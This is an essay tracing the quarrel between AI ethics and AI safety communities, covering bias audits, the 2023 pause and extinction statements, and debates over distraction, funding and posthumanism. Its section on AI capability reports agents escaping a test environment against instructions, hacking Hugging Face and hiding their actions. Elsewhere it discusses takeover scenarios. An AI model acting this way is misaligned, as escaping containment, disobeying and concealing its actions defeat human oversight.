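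By then, AI ethics scholars were arguing that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which became their main charge against AI safety. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who later founded the AI Now Institute with Meredith Whittaker, wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about superintelligence drew attention away from systems that were already making inequality worse. For example, some American courts used software to predict who would commit another crime, and ProPublica had found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. Crawford also observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, who perhaps had less to fear from such software. Her criticism was fairer to the headlines than to the 2015 letter, whose research agenda included some of the problems she cared about.

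Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru soon gave the field its best-known evidence. For *Gender Shades* (2018), they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran the photographs through programs that guess a person's gender, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each program was wrong about at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test later that year, all three companies had reduced their errors.

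Bostrom, by contrast, was reasoning about machines that didn't exist, so nobody could test his claims on a product, and no company could fix a fault and invite a second test. People used to audits could easily find his book speculative, while people who accepted its argument could just as easily see an audit as a small repair to a system that would soon be obsolete.

Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which became the main meeting for AI ethics. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same month and was more mixed, with work on both biased algorithms and controlling advanced AI.

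### Three attempts at peace

Seth Baum, who ran a small institute that studies global catastrophes, proposed a truce in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018). He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and argued that both disagreed more with AI researchers who pursued the subject for its intellectual interest and thought little about its effects on society than with each other. He thought both near-term and long-term problems would be easier to solve if more researchers cared about those effects. He also expected that futurists would often do better to campaign on present AI, because policymakers cared more about it. This was sensible advice, but a suspicious presentist could have read it as a plan to use present harms to promote futurist concerns.

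Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention. A year later, in a paper for the AIES conference, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Research on what today's recommendation algorithms could do to democracy over fifty years, for example, is near-term in the technology it studies but long-term in the effects it considers.

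Prunkl and Whittlestone's analysis is the most useful of the three because it shows how two people arguing about "long-term risk" can be disagreeing about different things. But the papers read more like an invitation from one side than an agreement between both. Baum and Ó hÉigeartaigh both worked at institutes for catastrophic risk, and it is hard to find a comparable invitation from the leading AI ethics scholars of those years.

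Google then gave AI ethics scholars a strong reason to distrust anyone close to the AI companies. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned that companies were training language models on more text than anybody could check, and that the models would repeat the prejudices in it. Such models also use a great deal of energy and produce fluent text that readers mistake for the work of a mind. The paper encouraged research "beyond ever larger language models".

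Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for doing so, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation. In February 2021 it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru and is listed on the paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell. Both women had lost their jobs after trying to change a company from inside. Meanwhile, AI safety researchers were taking jobs at the laboratories building ever larger models, hoping to make them safer from inside.

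### The pause letter and its critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce.

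The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and institutions to deal with economic disruption. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, which were familiar worries in AI ethics. It also asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. Most of the argument was about these last two questions.

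The letter listed technologies that society had already held back, including human cloning and germline engineering, to show that a pause was possible. Joy and McKibben had relied on similar precedents, and AI safety writers had spent years explaining why they didn't apply to AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who had co-written the 2013 survey that dismissed McKibben's examples, signed the letter. He wasn't necessarily contradicting himself, since a six-month pause is much less than the permanent relinquishment he and Sotala had called unviable.

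McKibben, who backed the letter, made an argument that an AI safety researcher might have used. He pointed out that the sun will last for billions of years, so humanity has plenty of time. If ordinary scientists need another generation or two to work out the structure of every protein, some people will die waiting for a drug, but he thought avoiding extinction justified the delay. Max More had found this kind of delay appalling in 2000. McKibben had already called AI an existential threat, alongside climate change and human genetic engineering, in his 2019 book *Falter*, Scientific American reported.

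The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* just above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On March 31, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including some that *Stochastic Parrots* had made, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported.

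They had three main objections. People who believe there is a mind inside ChatGPT will trust its output too readily. Talk of powerful digital minds also shifts blame from companies to machines, when responsibility "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). And they weren't surprised that such a letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which they associated with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the interests of people in the distant future. They described the longtermist future as one of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices.

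The objection about blame is a good one, because a company that presents its product as an uncontrollable force makes its own choices harder to see. The point about posthumans has a historical basis, since AI safety began among transhumanists, but it is weaker as an argument against the pause, which would have delayed that future. The two groups had also asked for similar things. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors asked researchers to look beyond ever larger models, and in 2023 the institute asked developers to step back from a race to build them. Bender and her co-authors could have supported a pause for their own reasons, but they would have had to endorse a description of the technology that they thought false and harmful.

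Other critics distrusted the people behind the letter. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's assumptions served the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, complained in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had promoted advanced AI as humanity's savior, persuaded billionaires to pay for it, and then panicked at the speed of progress. MIRI's early history partly supports this complaint.

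AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* quotes its managing director, Sarah Myers West, as saying that the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". No major laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed a moratorium, but that April Italy's privacy regulator used existing data protection law to keep ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks, an example of the kind of enforcement West described.

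The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers, concentrated economic power and environmental damage as serious problems, and said work on present and future risks was "not mutually exclusive". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. This was a fair defense, though the weapons campaign has not won a treaty. In September 2026, ministers at a forum the institute co-sponsored were still asking countries to begin negotiating one.

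The institute also said its staff had written the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI organizations. Other people saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. It named nobody who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* among those it had consulted, so they apparently hadn't seen the letter before they found their work cited in its footnotes. If the institute had asked them first, they might still have refused, but the public argument would probably have been less bitter.

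### Who signed the pause letter, and why

The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. Several signers were closer to the technology skeptics than to AI safety. Marc Rotenberg, a veteran privacy campaigner, signed, and the same week his organization asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed too, although in 2021 he had written that the AI to fear was already here, in workplaces and on social media. Other signers included Peter Asaro, a leading campaigner against killer robots, and Nicanor Perlas, an environmental activist from the Philippines. McKibben isn't among the prominent names the institute listed, despite his support.

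Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, a student and a recent graduate of MIT, asked 37 of the experts who had signed the letter calling for a pause why they did so. They reported in Communications of the ACM that many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and that many weren't mainly worried about existential risk. All of them thought companies were releasing advanced AI dangerously fast, and all worried about job losses. Some objected to the power of a small, homogeneous group of designers. Some also raised the working conditions of the people who label training data and the environmental impact of large models, both standard subjects in AI ethics.

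Thirty-seven interviewees can't represent more than thirty thousand signers, and experts who agree to an interview may be more thoughtful than most. Still, the results are evidence against seeing the signers as a bloc of longtermists. Some held much the same views as the scholars who were attacking the letter, and had signed because it was the only large protest available.

### Extinction in twenty-two words

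On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published another appeal, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed by that day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom appears among the prominent signers of the pause letter.

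The center kept the statement short on purpose. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explained that the signers didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, and that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, didn't want to push a long list of policies. The short statement let very different people sign, but it also let company leaders endorse a frightening sentence without promising to do anything. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, argued that doing so made their products sound powerful while leaving their options open. Bender responded on Twitter that people should worry about the real harms corporations were doing, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

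The signatories may have bothered AI ethics scholars more than the statement itself. Google had pushed out two of the field's leaders over a paper about its products, and now the head of Google's AI laboratory had signed a warning about extinction. Marian Croak, whom Google put in charge of responsible AI after Gebru left, signed it too. Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but the widely quoted statement left them out.

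McKibben signed this time. When Meyer asked whether he was taking attention away from climate change, McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. The Center for AI Safety's published list of signatories also includes Ray Kurzweil, who had defended most of the technologies in *Enough*. The two still disagreed about whether people should merge with machines, but extinction would rule out both the human life McKibben wanted to preserve and the posthuman life Kurzweil looked forward to.

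A signature on such a short statement reveals little about the signer's views. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, then wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which are worth taking seriously without panic. A few months later, an essay on Schneier on Security sorted the field into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. It sided largely with the reformers and warned against letting apocalyptic predictions distract people from nearer problems.

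### The FAccT statement and the people who crossed over

AI ethics scholars replied as a group in June, during their annual conference, FAccT, in Chicago. In a statement, the conference's executive committee welcomed the growing calls to develop AI in the public interest. It said that the community's research had long anticipated harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that tools to design, audit or resist such systems already existed. It asked policymakers to use them. The statement did not mention extinction or the Future of Life Institute. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported more than 150 signers, including Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office under President Biden. The number later passed 250.

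Gebru, Buolamwini and Myers West signed the FAccT statement. So did several people mainly concerned about catastrophe, including Yampolskiy, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Andrew Critch, who had all signed the pause letter. David Krueger of Cambridge and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, signed all three. Whittlestone, who had tried to retire the terms "near-term" and "long-term" three years earlier, signed the extinction statement. Bender and Mitchell are not on the FAccT list, though we can't infer their reasons from that alone.

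AI safety researchers signed the ethics community's statement fairly readily, but the best-known AI ethics scholars stayed off the other two. This may be partly because the FAccT committee asked less of signatories. People who feared extinction could also agree that biased algorithms were harmful and that regulators should act, but people who thought extinction talk was marketing believed that signing a sentence about extinction would help sell the product. In August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were still making that case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

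### How much of the quarrel was real?

The following year, Bristow and colleagues called the idea of two opposing camps a "false binary". They described the stereotype of each side and each side's complaints about the other, then asked which differences were real.

AI ethics scholars accused AI safety of elitism, of taking money and attention, and of assigning probabilities to disasters without evidence. Some traced its ideas to eugenics. AI safety researchers objected that their opponents answered arguments with insults and dismissed rapid progress in AI without explaining why it would stop. They compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues note that the two communities had often hardly dealt with each other, which made it easier to talk past one another.

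AI safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce AI systems nobody can control, while AI ethics scholars put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. Many other disputes follow from this one, including how to divide money and how far regulation should go. It also affects whether each side believes the other is sincere. Someone who thinks rogue AI is practically impossible will look for another reason why a company would warn about it, and profit is an obvious candidate.

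The groups also value different things. AI safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while AI ethics scholars give priority to people who are already badly off. They also disagree about responsibility, because AI safety researchers are more likely to think that competition among companies and countries leaves any one developer with little choice.

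Bristow and colleagues found much less disagreement about what to ask of governments. Both groups wanted strong regulation and supported many of the same proposals. Both thought technology companies usually didn't take responsibility seriously, and both blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability for the harm. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews support this finding, as does the Parrots authors' partial agreement with the pause letter.

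Calling the divide a "false binary" still goes too far. The two sides have a large disagreement about whether AI could escape human control, and goodwill won't settle it. The evidence for the analysis is also uneven. Bristow and colleagues say in an extended abstract that they drew heavily on press reports, blogs and social media, which are better evidence of what the loudest people said than of what most researchers thought. They believe only a minority rejects bridging the divide, but they offer no survey to support this.

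They suggest putting separate teams in charge of different risks within one institution, testing disputed claims with evidence, and bringing in the public. They also want people to acknowledge when they agree with the other side and to work on joint projects. Some AI ethics scholars would first want a concession that talk of existential risk helps AI companies, whether or not the risk is real.

One joint project had already started in October 2023, when the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a letter calling for three specific US policies to address both present harms and future threats. Encode Justice, a youth group, began in 2020 by opposing a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Its members had taken up AI as an issue because of the kind of software Crawford wrote about in 2016, and they were now campaigning with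 an organization that many AI ethics scholars had attacked that spring.

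## Which premises do the groups share, and which conflict?

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute could campaign together in 2023 because supporting the same demand rarely requires sharing every belief. Relinquishment critics, AI ethics scholars and AI safety researchers have all come to distrust the companies that build AI and want outsiders to have a say in what gets built. They disagree most about how capable AI will become and whether humanity should stay as it is. Evidence can settle the question of capability, and by autumn 2026 it mostly contradicted the skeptics. The second disagreement is about values, but few current demands depend on resolving it.

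### Where each group stands

Each cell in this table describes the people it names, and some of their colleagues would object.

| Question | Relinquishment critics | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI, or will it be? | Joy expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030. | Bender and Hanna see today's AI as elaborate autocomplete. | Yudkowsky expects superintelligence, and thinks nobody could control one built with current methods. |
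| Does harm come from the machine or the companies? | Joy feared machines that copy themselves, and blamed commercial pressure for the rush to build them. | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors hold the builders responsible. | Bostrom feared a capable machine with the wrong goals, whoever built it. |
| Should humanity stay as it is? | McKibben thinks people are good enough already. | Gebru and Torres reject the posthuman ideal and trace it to eugenics. | Bostrom counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster. |
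| Who may decide? | The ETC Group wanted society at large to assess a technology first. | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors want regulation to shape what corporations do. | Yudkowsky trusted leading researchers in 2001. The 2023 pause letter objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". |
| Which remedy fits? | Joy wanted to give up whole fields of research. | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors want transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor. | Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Yudkowsky now wants a halt. |

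The groups are closest on who may make decisions about new technology. The pause letter states that decisions about advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line that an ETC Group campaigner or an AI ethics scholar could have written.

The groups also share more concerns than their 2023 quarrel suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. AI safety campaigners talk more about weapons, and AI ethics scholars talk more about power and disinformation, but both groups consider all three risks real.

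*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems can also worsen other existential risks. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any official information would probably handle a deadly pandemic badly. If the paper is right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fix today's systems. It is unclear how strong that reason is, because the paper leaves estimating the size of the effect to later research.

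### What can AI do?

Bender and Hanna argue for skepticism in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips says they see AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents things, and existential risk as a scam. They also write in the book that "'AI' is a marketing term" (quoted in Voices of VR). In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) agrees that language models only copy and predict, and will never know or learn anything, however large they become.

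This position combines a claim about understanding with a claim about ability. A program trained on patterns of words may never grasp what the words mean, and philosophers can keep debating that whatever the program does. But Bender and Hanna's readers also conclude that such programs can't do much by themselves, which is no longer believable.

In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one, broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. According to Jacobin, they reached the open internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped during tests. A program can do harm, such as stealing a password, without understanding the text it processes in Bender's sense.

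Other parts of the skeptics' case have held up better. Bender and Gebru's 2021 warnings about prejudiced training text and misplaced trust in fluent output don't depend on the models being weak.

Some AI ethics scholars make arguments that don't depend on what AI will be unable to do. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Margaret Mitchell, object to treating artificial general intelligence as the guiding goal of AI research. They say this goal has mired the field in controversy instead of helping researchers agree on what to aim for. More capable AI wouldn't refute their objection, because a company could reach a goal that was a poor choice.

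Skeptics can also accept that AI is very capable and still doubt that it will cause extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument, made in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that a capable machine would seek power whatever its goal. It also notes that critics dispute the other main argument for extinction, which is about machines that rapidly improve themselves. Skeptics now have a stronger case for doubting extinction than for comparing AI to autocomplete.

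### Criti-hype and the boy who cried wolf

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. The critic accepts a company's claim that its product will transform the world but says the transformation will be terrible, so investors and governments hear from both that the product is extremely powerful. Phillips quotes the British writer Richard Seymour, who dismissed AI risk as "100 percent bullshit" that technology executives had promoted for over a decade as public relations.

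Phillips concedes that there have been many false alarms, including the nanotechnology scare of the early 2000s. Those mistakes are a reason to look harder at the evidence, but they don't show that there is no danger.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that there is a danger either. The criti-hype charge has a similar limit, because it concerns who gains from a warning, and a company can gain from a warning whether or not it is true.

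Actions are better evidence of sincerity when they require a sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Giving up a job there is more convincing than a chief executive's signature on a statement, although a sincere person can still be wrong. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 10 percent. A skeptic could reasonably ask why anyone who believes that would work at an AI company, and the usual answer is that somebody careful should be there.

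The magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI would actually kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes one route that needs no superintelligence. Researchers showed in 2022 that people could easily repurpose a system for designing medicines to design chemical weapons. It produced thousands of possible weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. This is only a partial answer to Robinson because chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, but Swoboda and colleagues add that similar methods might work for germs, which do.

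### Does the harm come from machines or from companies?

Many AI ethics scholars think AI is dangerous only because of what people do with it. Swoboda and colleagues lay out this reasoning as the "argument from human frailty": AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. Society already has other good reasons to reduce them, so on this argument there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

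They object that someone has to study takeovers to find out which human mistakes would cause one. They also argue that if every disaster counts as human failure because a person always made some decision along the way, the first step becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and they would probably get only one chance to respond correctly if superintelligence does threaten humanity.

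The groups disagree about whether companies are the whole problem. If they are, a publicly owned laboratory with no profit motive and very careful staff could build superintelligence safely. Bostrom's argument implies that even this laboratory could lose control of it, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people want it to have.

No such laboratory leads the field, so the two views often support the same policies. An AI safety researcher can describe the OpenAI escape as agents ignoring instructions, while an AI ethics scholar can describe it as a company running agents in a container that couldn't hold them. Both descriptions are accurate, and both give reason to let outsiders inspect the company.

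People who doubt existential risk sometimes say that humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". He meant to reassure people, but following his advice would mean practicing relinquishment. Others expect that people could refuse to give the machine weapons, or could unplug it. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could probably manipulate people and get around these later barriers, so they put more hope in decisions made before anyone builds it, and they read the 2023 pause letter as an example.

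### TESCREAL and the future of humanity

Gebru and Torres center their case against both the AI industry and AI safety on the question of humanity's future. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism, and rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the term while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site.

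Gebru and Torres begin their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, by arguing that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose, such as reading X-rays, because they know what would count as a failure. They say nobody has defined artificial general intelligence well enough to test its safety this way. They trace companies' pursuit of it to an ideology with roots in Anglo-American eugenics, the movement that tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think this ideology lets companies harm people now while promising to benefit all of humanity later. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes inheritable genetic modification as McKibben does, republished the paper's abstract.

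Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that people who argue about AI in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders miss. They tend to think, for example, that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But people who share these assumptions can reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI that could have saved them is delayed. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree about elections but little else. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds all of them.

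Defenders of the TESCREAL thesis can answer the charge of guilt by association by saying that the thesis concerns the ideas behind the race to build general AI, which individual researchers may not hold. Globaia makes this distinction in a summary of the paper for general readers. It is a good answer, but it makes the thesis less useful against any particular opponent, because a critic still has to address the arguments of a researcher who fears extinction but may not hold the ideology.

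The thesis is roughly right about the early history of AI safety, but it explains the AI race less well. The same circle produced people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, and companies would probably build general-purpose AI for the money anyway.

Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. In other writing Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, which goes further than the relinquishment Joy proposed. Brennan objects that for most of history only half of all children survived to age 15, compared with 96 percent now, but this objection doesn't apply to a moratorium limited to AI. Brennan also objects that an AI moratorium would need some threat of force behind it. That applies equally to Yudkowsky, who has openly accepted it.

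Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a more careful version of the case from within existential risk research. They say the field's founders combined three uncommon beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** posthuman lives could be far better than ours.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

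Bostrom built the first of these into his definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp point out that by this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can still be correct, but they think it's dangerous for a small group with unusual values to decide which risks everybody else should run. They would study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and involve the public in judging policies.

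The case for preventing extinction doesn't need posthumans, so this separation can work. Longtermists often multiply a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of future people. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save, on average,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

or 100 million. Many people distrust such calculations, because they could justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule chance of helping the distant future.

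The argument for reducing AI risk can be made by counting only the 8 billion or so people alive now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Five percent of 8 billion is 400 million expected deaths. McKibben could accept this argument without giving up anything he wrote in *Enough*. Torres and Gebru could accept the arithmetic too, but would say that the 5 percent is an unsupported guess. The main disagreement is then about facts, as Brennan says.

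### Can engineers act on the demands of AI ethics?

Engineers sometimes complain that AI ethics doesn't tell them what to build. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Justice and inclusion may be the right aims, but they don't specify what to change in a model.

This is unfair to the best-known work in the field, *Gender Shades*, which gave companies their error rates for particular groups of people. The companies then lowered those rates. Other demands are meant for people outside the companies. If the police shouldn't use face recognition at a protest, a more accurate program doesn't help, and a city council or a court has to forbid its use.

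AI safety has a similar problem. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is under human control, so researchers use benchmarks as stand-ins. Roytburg and Miller note that critics call some of this work "safetywashing". Gebru and Torres's point about testing undefined systems also applies here, and it's the part of their paper that AI safety researchers should take most seriously.

The scoping complaint is most justified when applied to public policy. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. Many recommendations used terms such as "high-risk" and "transparency" without defining them. Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, but didn't say which laws to update or how.

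### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Scholars and journalists have argued for years that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The distraction argument concerns the effects of such talk, so it could be true or false however likely extinction is.

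Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it on public opinion in 2024 with three online experiments involving 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

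The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. The P values, which Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, are the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

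| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

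Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Jobs and children motivated people most, and existential risk least. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work. If they are right, campaigners who want to stop superintelligence have good reason to talk about present harms as well.

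However, the Zurich experiments can't show what happens to money or to lawmakers' time. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a committee has to divide limited hours among subjects. The researchers also didn't ask editors what they leave out when they run a story about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly observes that the results count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

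#### Money

AI safety has received much more money from some of the largest donors than AI ethics has. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. The Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By comparison, the Ford Foundation's August 2023 grant to Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, was about $1.3 million over three years.

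But a funding gap doesn't prove that one field took money from the other. The Ford grant came after the extinction statement and was more than twice the size of the previous grant, despite covering a shorter period. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. And if AI safety donors hadn't funded that field, they might have funded malaria nets or pandemic research, as many effective altruists do, rather than audits of hiring software.

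Donors' money may have bought the movement influence, though. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* attributes the movement's rise in leading AI companies partly to its close relationship with major donors. Its presence there and in policy discussions then helped it become mainstream in the 2020s. The distraction argument is probably strongest when applied to access to officials, which is scarcer than public concern.

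#### Lawmakers' attention

Swoboda and colleagues examined four ways talk of extinction might distract people: by attracting investment, by letting executives dominate policy discussions, by helping companies keep the conversation on the future, and by turning legislators toward future AI. They found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but readers can check most of the evidence.

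They concede that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk, and compare this to a climate summit that discusses global warming instead of local air pollution. The comparison isn't very good, because AI companies hire low-paid contractors across borders and sell the same biased software in many countries, so low pay and bias also belong at an international meeting.

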